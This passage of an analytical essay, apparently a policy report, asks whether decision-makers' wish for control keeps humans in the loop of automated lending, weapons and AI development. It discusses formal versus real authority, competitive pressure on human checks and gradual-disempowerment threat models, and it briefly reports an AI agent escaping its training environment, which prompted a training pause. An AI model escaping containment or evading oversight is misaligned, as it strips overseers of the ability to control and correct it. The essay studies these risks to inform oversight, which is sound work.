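# Does the wish to keep control keep humans in the decision loop?

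## What it means to keep a human in the decision loop

A human in the loop is a person whose approval an automated system needs before a decision takes effect. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the phrase in a 1965 review for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human and those without. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace its present use to aviation, where the human was there to prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorized the serious actions; and machine learning, where the human's answers helped train the system. Lawmakers, armed forces and software companies now apply the phrase to programs that help decide who gets a loan or a job, or what a weapon strikes.

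Many people expect humans to stay in the decision loop because decision-makers like being in control and so will keep humans in charge of automated systems. We call this argument "the reassurance".

A similar claim is common in military circles. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) describes many panels where US defense officials told worried audiences that Department of Defense policy would always keep a human in the loop. According to the essay, the department has never had such a policy. The officials appealed to a rule, whereas the reassurance considered in this report relies on the wish to keep control. Where no rule exists, that wish alone has to keep humans in the loop.

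The argument that the wish to keep control will keep humans in the decision loop assumes that decision-makers want control, that they can act on that wish even when a rival, a budget or a deadline pushes the other way, and that when they do, a person will end up making the decisions. Each assumption can fail on its own. A bank's chief executive may not care who approves small loans, or may care but be unable to pay staff to do it. She could also get exactly the control she wanted without any human deciding on a loan, an important possibility that is easy to miss.

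### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose a bank uses a program that reads loan applications, estimates the chance that each applicant will fail to repay, and recommends approval or refusal. The bank can include a person in this process in several ways.

A loan officer is in the loop if they must approve each recommendation before the bank makes an offer, so lending stops when they go home. The officer is on the loop if the program sends out offers by itself while the officer watches and can hold one back. In that case, offers keep going out after the officer leaves. People are out of the loop if the program approves the loan and pays the money before anyone could step in. This is already ordinary business. Upstart, an American lending platform, reports that more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, with no human intervention on its part.

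*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human in the loop from a human on the loop by their causal roles. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without the human's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but the human can prevent, change or override them. The paper compares the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

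Their use of "on the loop" is wider than usual because it includes people who read the logs once a week or set limits in advance. The narrower sense is more useful for a single loan, because a weekly audit cannot stop a loan that the bank has already paid out. The auditor is out of the loop for that loan, even if the audit changes next week's lending.

A weakness of the labels is that they depend on how the process is defined, as DiNapoli illustrates with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the process is driving the car, the driver who steers and switches the feature on is in the loop. If the process is keeping a distance from the next vehicle, the same driver, doing the same things, is on the loop. The US Air Force has a similar problem with the unmanned aircraft it is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters. A former Air Force secretary described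 the pilot as "calling plays" for them. That pilot could be classed as on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a human who only gives the initial order as out of it.

DiNapoli concludes that the Department of Defense should drop the loop terms, partly because they set no minimum for how much the human has to do. The examples don't seem to require going that far, since the confusion mostly goes away once one specifies which decision is meant. A loan officer who approves every loan but cannot change the interest rate the program sets is in the loop for the loan but not for the rate. The lack of a minimum is a harder problem, which no choice of terms would solve.

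### What there is to control

The loop terms describe a person's relation to particular decisions as the system makes them. Someone who wants control may want something else. At the bank there are at least four things to have control over:

- the single decision, such as whether this applicant gets this loan;
- the power to stop the system, for one loan or for all of them;
- the rules it follows, such as the lowest acceptable score or the largest loan it may grant;
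- whether the bank uses the program at all.

Different people usually hold these powers. The loan officer decides individual cases, a head of risk may be able to halt the program for the afternoon, a credit committee writes the rules, and the board decides whether to buy the program and whether to keep it. A bank could dismiss every loan officer without taking any power from the committee or the board.

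In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) give a general reason to distinguish being in control from being in the decision loop. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and note that it is always relative to who holds it and at what level. Losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a board whose goal is a profitable loan book with few defaults can be in control of that goal without seeing a single application.

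Baum and Laux make a similar point about rules. Someone can review whether each decision was acceptable, or set limits in advance by asking whether the range of decisions open to the system is narrow enough. They give the example of a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency before any human could intervene. A person can still adjust how sensitive the brakes are, inspect the results and adjust them again. They think this kind of control may still work for systems that act too quickly for anyone to review.

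But it also has limits. Rules cover the cases their authors foresaw, and a committee that never looks at refused applications will not learn that its rules exclude the wrong people. The power to stop a program does little good if nobody notices when it should be stopped. And a board with the formal power to scrap the program may find, years later, that the bank no longer employs anyone who can judge a loan without it.

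The claim that "humans will stay in control" can therefore be true of a lender's board even if people no longer control individual loan decisions. It is most plausible for setting rules and choosing to use a system, since giving those up would mean giving up the business. It is less plausible for single decisions, which are what most people picture when someone promises them a human in the loop.

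### Formal and real authority

Even for a single decision, a person can have the right to make it without actually making it. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) supplied the standard terms in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over what the organization decides, whoever holds the right.

Their account concerns a superior and a subordinate. The subordinate studies the possible projects and recommends one. The superior can always overrule him, and she chooses how much effort to put into learning about the projects herself. If she has learned enough, she picks the project she likes best, and her authority is real as well as formal. If she has not, she does best to approve his proposal, because a project she chose herself might turn out worse. He then has the real authority, although she still has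 the right to decide.

In this account, the superior approves without checking because approving is sensible given what she knows; she need not be lazy or weak-willed. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including a superior with too many matters to attend to and decisions too urgent to examine thoroughly. They had human subordinates in mind, but their reasoning applies whenever the recommender knows more than the person approving. A loan officer is in much the same position if she has a long queue and relies on recommendations from a program that has processed far more data than she can read.

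A German case shows this happening at a bank. The credit agency SCHUFA calculated a score for a loan applicant, and the bank turned the applicant down. According to the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a bank employee made the final decision, so a human was in the loop. But the German court that referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) described a low score as leading to refusal "in almost all cases", as Verfassungsblog (2023) reports. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU relied on that description and treated the score itself as an automated decision, because the bank drew on it so heavily. The employee had formal authority over the refusals but appears to have had very little real authority. The employee may have had more to decide when applicants scored well.

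The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Some overseers also lack the authority to act on their objections. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set school grades in 2020, it appointed an external advisory group but gave it no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

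### The person who wants control and the person in the loop

The term "decision-makers" in the reassurance groups together people with different roles. In most organizations, the person who strongly wants control and has the power to act on that wish is an executive or a general. The person in the loop is a reviewer, a clerk or a crew member, whose interests can conflict with those of the executive or general.

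A bank's chief executive might want to stop lending to applicants below a certain score. She can tell her loan officers to do this, but one makes exceptions for longtime customers and another lends more freely near the end of a quarter to meet sales targets. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the officers' real authority is a loss of control for the executive, because a subordinate recommends what suits his own career or saves him effort. A program applies the cutoff to everyone, so the executive gains control by replacing the officers with one, which takes humans out of the loop. A general who wants a gun crew to follow the rules of engagement exactly could reason the same way.

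The last step of the reassurance fails in this case. The executive wanted control and took steps that secured it, and those steps left no person deciding on loans.

The executive gains only if the program does what she intends, which she may be badly placed to know. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, an essay on AI in warfare, argues that the more of the reasoning automation takes over, the less people own the system. It also warns that a system that controls people's options can steer them, often without their noticing, toward choices they might not have made alone. In the SCHUFA case, an outside agency produced the score, so the bank's executives did not control how applicants earned a good one. When the loan officer loses real authority, then, some of it may go to the executive and some may go outside the bank.

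In other settings, the person who would have control also has to make the decisions, so these settings test the wish for control most directly. A 2024 White House framework barred federal agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Keeping a human in the loop there protects the president's authority. Mitchell and colleagues note that the user of an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, is also its overseer, since the agent asks the user for permission as it goes.

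### When the wish has held, and when it has eroded

The wish for control has held where a person wanted control over a particular decision, a machine could have taken it over, and the person still actually makes it. This means the person has the information and time to reach a different answer from the machine's, has the authority to act on that answer, and changes the outcome by doing so. The wish has eroded where the person has lost either the formal authority to decide or the real power to do so. For example, a bank may abolish the loan officer's post, or it may keep the officer but arrange the work so that the program's answer goes through whatever the officer thinks.

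The automation of a task isn't evidence that the wish to keep control failed if nobody minded giving the task up, and a human's presence isn't evidence that the wish prevailed if no machine could yet do the task. When an executive removes a reviewer to increase her own control, her wish prevails, but the reassurance that a human would decide still fails.

Real authority is hard to observe. An officer who accepts 99 of 100 recommendations may be approving them without checking, or may be checking each one and finding the program nearly always right. The informative cases are the ones where the machine is wrong. EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Although the radiologists were free to disagree, incorrect suggestions swayed their readings and significantly reduced their accuracy.

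Working conditions are a second kind of evidence. A checklist from EDPS (2026) is based on the view that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on how an organization designs and carries it out. In its summary of the checklist, the law firm DLA Piper highlights whether operators have the authority to override, suspend or disregard an output. The firm adds that a document may place a person in the loop while the workflow gives that person little time.

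Regulators mostly want to know whether the human improves the decisions. The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" only if it improves their quality. But a person can control decisions without improving them. A loan officer who overrules a good program out of prejudice is still deciding, even though she makes the bank's lending worse. In testing whether the wish to keep control keeps humans in the loop, her case counts as one where it did.

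There are three main positions on how such cases will usually turn out. The first is that the wish for control is enough, because people in charge value deciding and will keep doing it. The second is that competition overrides the wish, because those who insist on deciding for themselves fall behind rivals who do not. The third is that people keep their formal authority but stop deciding, and the machine's answers determine the outcome.

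## The case that people in charge will not give up control

People who think the wish for control is enough to keep humans in the decision loop usually give specific reasons for thinking so. Some argue that shareholders, executives and politicians would have to agree to lose power, which they are unlikely to do. Others, mainly discussing armed forces, argue that commanders want reliable weapons because they may die if those weapons fail. A third argument is that companies avoid AI they cannot control because its mistakes cost too much. These arguments support the claim that people will stay in charge of automated systems better than the claim that they will stay in the decision loop. Someone could accept all three and still expect most individual decisions to pass to machines.

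### Self-interest

Some researchers worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over companies and governments as AI takes over the work, without any machine seizing power. Others reply that people who hold power now would have to give it away, against their own interests. Suppose a bank's board considers putting an AI system in charge, with instructions to pursue the bank's mission and no way for the directors to remove it. The directors would probably notice that they would lose their positions and that the shareholders would lose their say over the profits.

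People in charge could also use AI systems to help them keep control. A director can ask one how a proposed change would affect her own position, and vote against the change if the system predicts that it will leave the board powerless in five years. Shareholders and citizens can do the same. If the owners of a few organizations still lost control of them, the courts and all the other organizations could act against those few.

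For this to work, each director only has to protect her own power. She does not have to cooperate with rivals or care about humanity, which is an advantage over plans that depend on an agreement between competitors.

The obvious problem is a rival who doesn't mind giving up control. A simple model roughly estimates how much that rival might gain. Two AI companies compete, and whichever finishes first takes everything. One only wants its AI systems to win, while the other, more cautious company also wants its own people to stay in charge. The cautious company is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead.

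If AI systems are aligned, meaning that each reliably tries to do what its owner wants, the cautious company can tell its systems to compete as hard as possible and leave the final say over the winnings to their owners. That instruction makes the company almost no less competitive, so it wins about half the time. If alignment is still unsolved, the company might spend a month working on it while its rival carries on. It then finishes first only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. If the month of work succeeds half the time, the chance that the company wins with its people in charge is 2/6 × 1/2, or 1/6, so insisting on control has reduced its chance of winning by two thirds.

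The numbers are guesses, and a month's delay would do less harm in most markets. But the model shows that the argument depends on keeping control causing either little delay or a delay that happens only once. If the cautious company had to spend another month on safety after every advance, its chances would keep falling. People who think competition overrides the wish for control expect the delays to recur.

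The argument also shows less than it first seems to. In the model, the cautious company's people own the winnings, but its AI systems make the decisions that earn them. Someone who argues from self-interest can accept this, because an owner whose aligned system is more capable than she is does better to let it decide than to take its advice and decide herself. The argument also doesn't show that most people keep any power, since it is just as sound if a few owners keep everything and everyone else loses their job.

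The point about asking for advice is also weaker than it looks. In Aghion and Tirole's account, a superior does best to approve what a better-informed subordinate proposes. A director who cannot judge for herself whether a system is taking over the bank is in a similar position. Her vote protects her if the advice is honest and competent, but otherwise the adviser has real authority over the decision that was supposed to protect all other decisions.

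### Reliability

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons, told Schneider in March 2026 that nobody wants weapons to work more than armed forces do. Unsafe or unreliable weapons don't work well, he argued in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, and their users' lives may depend on them, so those users are "strongly incentivized to get it right". He added that armed forces are fairly conservative about weapons and test them before use. For these reasons, he is not very worried about an American drone swarm running out of control. A person would still have to activate the swarm and would answer for the results.

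An older version of the argument is that an autonomous weapon could mistake its own side for the enemy and kill many people before anyone intervened. *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer, 2016) gives this risk of friendly fire as a reason for armed forces to keep humans in the chain of decisions as a fail-safe. Of the arguments considered here, this one comes closest to supporting the reassurance as most people understand it, because it puts a person near the individual decision to fire.

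However, wanting a weapon to work is different from wanting a person to operate it, as Horowitz's own examples show. A pilot who fires a radar-guided missile of the kind in use since the 1980s has no control over it after launch, even if the radar it finds is on the roof of a hospital. In Ukraine, Russian jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so some Ukrainian drones can now complete the last kilometer by themselves. Horowitz considers this necessary for forces that face heavy jamming. A commander who buys such a drone takes the pilot out of the loop for the final approach because she wants it to be reliable.

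The same reasoning applies wherever the machine is better. When Schneider compared autonomous weapons with driverless cars, Horowitz replied that a system more accurate than an exhausted 18-year-old seems like a better weapon, provided a human remains responsible for its use. He expects that a trained commander will still make the decision to deploy the weapon, in circumstances she believes are lawful. In the loan example, her decision is closer to deciding whether to use the program than to deciding who gets a loan.

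Horowitz is more concerned about senior leaders than about people in the field. The US armed forces already have Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources for commanders and may come to recommend increasingly specific courses of action. He fears automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Procedures, training and incentives keep people in the field careful but do not necessarily apply at the top, where a leader who knows little about AI may trust it too much. This exception weakens the case that people in charge will not give up control, because senior leaders are the people whose wish for control should matter most.

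Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, was one of the officials who most firmly expressed the wish to keep control, but he too worried about competition. In March 2016 he said, "We will not delegate lethal authority for a machine to make a decision." Sauer records that Work made an exception for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. Work also said that the United States might face a rival more willing to delegate, and that it had not fully figured out how it would then compete.

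### The market

Civilian companies may keep AI under control because doing so is profitable. A system that makes too many mistakes drives away customers and attracts lawsuits. If that pressure is strong enough, a growing share of human work will be telling AI systems what to do and checking how they do it.

Self-driving cars offer some support for this view. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and pulled ahead of its American rivals. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had a worse safety record, and shut down after a regulator took away its license. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. These are only a few companies, though, and the regulator's role means that customer choice doesn't fully explain the outcome. Waymo, the company most careful about control, also succeeded with a driverless car, which took the human out of the loop for every turn and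 stop.

The market works less well when errors are hard to see. Epic, a maker of hospital software, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in the company's own tests, partly because it took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Mistakes like these make a product less valuable, as the argument requires, but hospitals were using the tool before the problem was discovered.

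A company also has less reason to prevent errors when other people bear the losses. American clothing factories once neglected fire safety, and steamboat and mining companies were also careless, until regulation made this expensive for them. Similarly, when a lending program wrongly refuses an applicant, he bears much of the loss, and the bank may never learn that he would have repaid. Market pressure therefore needs to be backed by regulation when the person affected is not the paying customer. The market argument is also hard to extend to weapons, because armed forces do not compete for customers and keep many of their capabilities secret.

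Even where the market encourages human control, it tends to discourage approval of each decision, because approving every one uses up much of the time and money that automation saves. Either the approver starts accepting everything, or a competitor without an approver offers the same service for less. So someone can believe that market forces will keep AI under human control and still agree with both rival positions about the human in the loop.

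Control would have to come from elsewhere:

- audits before a system goes into use and at intervals afterward;
- monitoring that alerts a person when the system behaves unexpectedly;
- limits on the data and tools it can reach;
- automatic cutoffs, and designs that let people reverse what it has done.

In nuclear reactors, narrow automatic systems already handle what happens too fast for people, while the staff remain in control of the plant. Companies will always be tempted to let a system carry out longer tasks without interruption, because each check takes time. The hope is that the resulting errors will cost them enough to deter them.

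### What leaders said in November 2026

Evidence that people at the top want humans to keep control is easy to find. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he and its president, Greg Brockman, agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Altman was responding to a view he hears in Silicon Valley that a gradual handover will or should happen. But he treated how to prevent one as an open question, given the pressure on companies and what their rivals might try, according to a Ukrainian account of the event, Сизов's *Сем Альтман застерігає від майбутнього, де штучний інтелект, а не люди, керуватиме* (2026).

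Twelve days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman gave human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human abilities. They would rather never build superintelligence than have humanity give up control over its future. As Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they proposed that AI companies agree on limits that loosen as safety methods improve. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

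On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, says he will seek an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026), Altman, Meta's Alexandr Wang and Anthropic's Dario Amodei also think humans should retain authority over society's future, but they differ on whether people could surrender that authority or become unable to exercise it.

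Statements like these are easy to make. OpenAI gave a better sign that the wish affects behavior in September 2026, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped the closed environment in which the company was training it. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman say the pause came "at a real competitive cost". If so, people in charge used their power to stop a system despite competitive pressure to continue.

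OpenAI's leaders are less optimistic than those who expect self-interest to keep humans in control. They want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, whereas self-interest is supposed to work without coordination. They also doubt that alignment would be enough. Even if AI were perfectly aligned, they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

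These leaders mostly mean control on the loop. Altman and Brockman would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what AI models do. Burnham wants people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. None of them promises that a person will approve each decision. They may also disagree about who should be in control. Burnham says elected governments must shape AI's future, and a government could gain control by taking some from OpenAI.

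Burnham's most immediate worry is that AI development might soon involve little or no human input, a warning he gave after talking to AI company leaders and Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If Burnham is right, humans could soon be out of the loop at the companies whose leaders say most firmly that people must stay in control.

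### What each argument predicts

The arguments lead to different expectations about automated systems:

- **Self-interest:** Owners and leaders should keep the power to replace or shut down their systems, even without agreements between rivals. Automation should mostly take decisions away from their subordinates. A board that wanted to withdraw a system and found that it no longer could would be strong evidence against this.
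- **Reliability:** Armed forces should test autonomous weapons thoroughly and keep a person wherever that person catches the machine's mistakes. They should remove the person where the machine does better or where communications fail. Crews whose lives depend on a system should be hard to lull into trusting it, while senior leaders may trust their tools too readily. It would count against the argument if crews made the same mistake, or if a force adopted a weapon it knew to be unreliable because a rival had one.
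- **The market:** Companies should move people from approving decisions to auditing and monitoring them, and those that neglect control should lose business. Badly controlled systems should last longest where somebody other than the company or its customers pays for the errors.

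## The case that competition overrides the wish for control

A bank's board may want people to approve its loans but be unable to afford their salaries. If a rival lends faster and more cheaply without loan officers, the board has to let its own officers go or lose customers. People who think competition overrides the wish for control accept that leaders have this wish, but think that those who act on it lose ground to those who don't, until few leaders who act on it are left.

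Some people who argue that competition overrides the wish for control conclude that eventually nobody will be in control, including boards and governments. Their argument gives a much stronger reason to expect that people will stop making individual decisions than that boards and governments will lose control.

### Why institutions have served people

Companies and governments mostly do things that people want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to deliberate pressure, such as voting, strikes and choices about what to buy, but suggests that it may matter more that institutions have always needed people to function. A company needs workers, who spend their wages as customers. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to labor. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, which gives it a reason to educate its citizens and listen to them.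 Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse orders.

That reason weakens if AI systems do most of the work. A company can then do without workers, and a state can tax AI profits instead of wages. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, whose governments rely on oil or similar income rather than taxes. These governments depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

Competition explains why leaders would let AI systems replace humans in making decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investments, suppliers and the use of resources. A company that insisted on strict human oversight would fall behind, perhaps so far that it could no longer compete. They expect the same among states, where a government that relied on humans for defense or economic planning would lose power to one that did not. The change also reinforces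 itself. A bank that expects to soon automate lending has little reason to train new loan officers, and a few years later fewer of its staff can do the job.

In this account, people as a whole can lose influence even if each AI system does what its owner asked.

The comparison with rentier states supports only part of the conclusion, because it suggests that ordinary people could lose control while the people at the top gain it. Oil money weakens citizens but strengthens rulers, who can use it to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues also note that AI officials, if a government can control them, would not build up their own power or challenge orders out of conviction. A ruler might welcome such officials for the same reason that a bank executive might prefer a program to loan officers who make exceptions.

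### Two teams

A model with two teams isolates the effect of competition. Each team consists of humans and AI systems, with the humans in charge at the start. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same thing, but only if its humans are certain to stay in charge. The team with more power at the end of the week survives. The model predicts that team A will survive, but its humans will no longer be in charge.

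Team B can at best match team A, because team A can use every plan open to team B as well as plans that team B has ruled out. We can infer from this which team falls behind, but not by how much. The model also simply assumes that the team with less power is finished.

Suppose team A grows by 3% a week, while human checks slow team B to 2%. If both start at 1, after 52 weeks team A has reached 1.03<sup>52</sup>, or about 4.65, and team B 1.02<sup>52</sup>, or about 2.80. Team A now holds about 62% of the combined total. After five years at these rates, it would hold about 93%.

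Team B has still almost tripled in size by the end of the first year. If both teams can stay in business, team B's humans control a shrinking share of a growing total, which many boards would accept. Those humans lose control only if team A can use its lead to push team B out of business.

The pace matters too. If the same growth rates were yearly instead of weekly, team A would need 52 years to reach 62%. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed reply to Kulveit and colleagues, Tom Davidson argues that people could watch a gradual process unfold, understand it better than they can now, and respond with the help of AI. His argument is more convincing if the process takes 52 years than if it takes 52 weeks.

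Formal models cover parts of the argument. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) treats AI agents inside companies rather like competing organisms, which spread if they predict accurately and earn profits, and adds institutions as a counterweight. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews an evolutionary game, a model in which strategies that earn more become more common. Players can act for themselves or choose a ready-made agent to act for them, and choosing the agent earns the most in the long run. But the players are trying to cooperate against a shared risk, so the result doesn't show whether a company with human checks would lose to one without them.

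### What the checks cost

The two-team argument fails without the gap between 3% and 2%. That gap could be tiny if AI systems are aligned and their owners keep only the final say over the winnings, as noted in the argument from self-interest.

Requiring human approval for each decision slows the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes how the steps humans still perform in AI research become bottlenecks once most other steps are automated. It cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without these waits, a session would finish in about a fifth of the time.

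This figure probably overstates how much checks slow the work. Some of the waiting must be for new instructions rather than for approval, and a programmer can attend to one session while several others wait. But the figure shows why a company in a hurry would want fewer pauses. According to the paper, AI agents are taking over the review of other agents' work as well as the work itself.

Competition therefore puts much more pressure on some kinds of control than on others. An annual vote on whether to keep a lending program costs a bank almost nothing, so a board under pressure would give up its loan officers long before it gave up the vote.

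### Whether rivals can push each other out

Suppose two companies each spend $10,000 a month. One employs a person for $5,000 and spends the rest on five AI workers, each of which does as much as the person. The other buys ten AI workers. The second company produces ten units of work and the first produces six, so investors prefer the second, and it can cut prices until the first has no customers. Some stock exchanges lost business in a similar way because they kept their trading floors.

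This mechanism works only where customers or investors can leave. A court doesn't lose cases to a faster court, and a taxpayer can't switch to another tax office. These institutions may still automate to save money, but no competitor can force a legislature to stop paying for human judges. A company with a monopoly, or with customers who will pay extra to deal with a person, also has some room to keep humans in the decision loop.

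Competition among states would work through defeat in war or a slow loss of economic and diplomatic influence. The pressure could be intense in an arms race, but it is much weaker for a small country whose safety depends on alliances, or for decisions that have little to do with national power.

### What happens when the machine is wrong

The main reason for having checks is to catch mistakes, and the two-team model leaves this out. Suppose that handing over decisions brings a weekly chance *p* of losing half of everything, and that human checks would prevent every such loss. Team A's expected growth factor is then 1.03 × (1 − *p*/2) a week, against 1.02 for team B. Team B's is higher when *p* is above about 1.9%.

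A 1.9% chance of disaster each week amounts to about one disaster a year, so the checks are worthwhile only if disasters are quite common or much larger. Checks that miss some mistakes are worth less. If the reviewers approve whatever the machine proposes, team B gives up a percentage point of growth every week without preventing any disasters.

The average is also misleading. The table below shows how a team that hands over control would do after a year, starting from 1. The team that keeps its checks reaches 2.80.

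| Weekly chance of losing half | Average size after a year | Chance of a year without a loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 4.65 | 100% |
| 1% | 3.58 | 59% |
| 2% | 2.76 | 35% |
| 5% | 1.25 | 7% |

At 5%, handing over is a terrible bet, but a team that gets through the year without a loss still reaches 4.65, far ahead of the cautious team. If ten teams take the bet and their luck is independent, the chance that at least one avoids a loss all year is about 51%. So the market leader after a year could easily be a company that took a foolish risk and got lucky, and other companies may copy it. The leader faces the same risk the following year, but that helps the cautious team only if it is still in business.

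Suppose instead that outsiders bear nine tenths of each loss, so that team A loses only 5% of what it has in a disaster. The total damage is the same as before, but the weekly chance of a disaster would have to exceed about 19% before checks made the team better off. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, written by one of *Gradual Disempowerment*'s coauthors, makes a similar point by comparing AI to a button that pays whoever presses it $1,000,000 and slightly warms the planet each time.

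The same essay accepts that the market would reward trustworthy AI if trustworthiness required no trade-offs. But an AI system can be like an employee nobody trusts who is too skilled to leave idle, and companies may feel forced to use it despite clear warning signs.

Losses from removing human checks do little to protect those checks if they come late. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models how reliance on AI can bring a short-term gain followed by long-term losses. A bank that kept its loan officers would eventually benefit from their skill, but only if it survived the years in which its rivals were cheaper. By contrast, the self-driving company Cruise made visible errors, and a regulator quickly penalized it for them.

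### Rules that bind everyone

If a rule made team A keep the same checks as team B, both would grow at 2% a week and each would hold half of the total indefinitely. The checks would still burden both teams, but neither would fall behind the other by keeping them. Competition can therefore override the wish for control only where no such rule exists or where some rivals can escape it. For example, a national law binds two banks in the same country but may not help either against a foreign lender.

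Davidson thinks the people who matter could agree on rules. He expects a few states and a few large companies to lead in AI, and governments can regulate the companies. Leaders who deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to cooperate, because a leader who cheated would lose the others' cooperation later. Truthful AI advisers could also help them make a deal. He finds it hard to see how the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of the main AI companies would all fail to save themselves.

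He also gives a good account of how they might fail. There could be around 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of officials and executives who each have some say. A government might need to inspect another country's training data and code to check that its AI would keep to an agreement, and the other country would refuse for fear of losing its secrets. In the comments on the essay, a *Gradual Disempowerment* coauthor adds that the parties would have to divide the gains from cooperating, and no division is clearly correct.

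Kulveit and colleagues also warn that the rule-makers are under pressure themselves. AI companies have a reason to lobby against some regulation, and states want the economic and military benefits of AI. This makes a binding rule harder to get, though not impossible, since states already regulate many industries against their owners' wishes.

### Who ends up in control

Even if no agreement holds, Davidson doubds that competition would take power away from everyone, since an investor could match any rival by no longer checking her AI's decisions at all, and would still own the profits. He therefore expects power to concentrate among capital owners, executives and officials. He can imagine all humans losing power even with aligned AI, but guesses this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

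Like Kulveit and colleagues, Davidson expects humans to leave the decision loop and do "~none of the work and decision-making". He thinks this would be good if the AI systems were aligned, because people are less competent. He disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about whether the bank's owners would still be in control after AI replaced the loan officer.

The coauthor who raised the problem of dividing the gains thinks some owners might give up control knowingly. A leader might agree to let AI take over in a hundred years in return for wealth and power until then. Anyone who refused would have to compete in the meantime with people who had accepted. An executive who expects to retire in five years has even less reason to refuse.

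Kulveit replies to Davidson that owning something on paper may not be enough to keep control of it. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that began collecting customs around the 13th century. The king once had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. Today the authority collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say. Kulveit asks why people with formal power over AI systems should expect to keep more real power than the king did.

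Another commenter on Davidson's essay objected that kings did not lose their power through gradual drift. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was overthrown after defying it. The American colonies broke away by force, and the French executed Louis XVI. On this account, British kings peacefully gave up most of their remaining power only after seeing what happened to those who refused. The equivalent would be AI systems violently taking over a few countries while the rest surrendered, which is much closer to a sudden takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

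The objection seems right about the largest losses. Kings who wanted control fought for it, which supports the view that people in charge don't simply give it up, but also shows that wanting control was not enough to keep it. Neither account is an example of the two-team model, however, because neither claims that kingdoms where the king kept making the decisions lost to kingdoms where he did not. In both accounts, power also went to other people, so the history of kings is weak evidence that everyone could lose control at once.

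The same commenter acknowledged that persuasion played a part. Aristocrats read the best writers, most of whom were commoners, because they were witty, and some came to believe that the people should have more power. Davidson imagines competition causing a similar change, in which people who profit from handing decisions to AI gradually adopt beliefs that make doing so seem right. He finds the story coherent but doubts that beliefs would change that much. If they did, the wish for control would not keep humans in the decision loop, because the people in charge would no longer have it.

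## The case that people keep their place but stop deciding

People who hold the third position think that the wish for control usually keeps people in their posts, but that they gradually stop making the decisions. For example, officials at a tax office, which faces no competition, may keep their jobs but end up approving whatever a program recommends.

The argument is much older than today's AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) applied it to aircraft and to plants that run continuous industrial processes. She expected people to remain in automated systems, partly because the public would not accept dangerous systems without them, but she doubted that they could do the work their employers kept them for.

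### How watching makes people worse at acting

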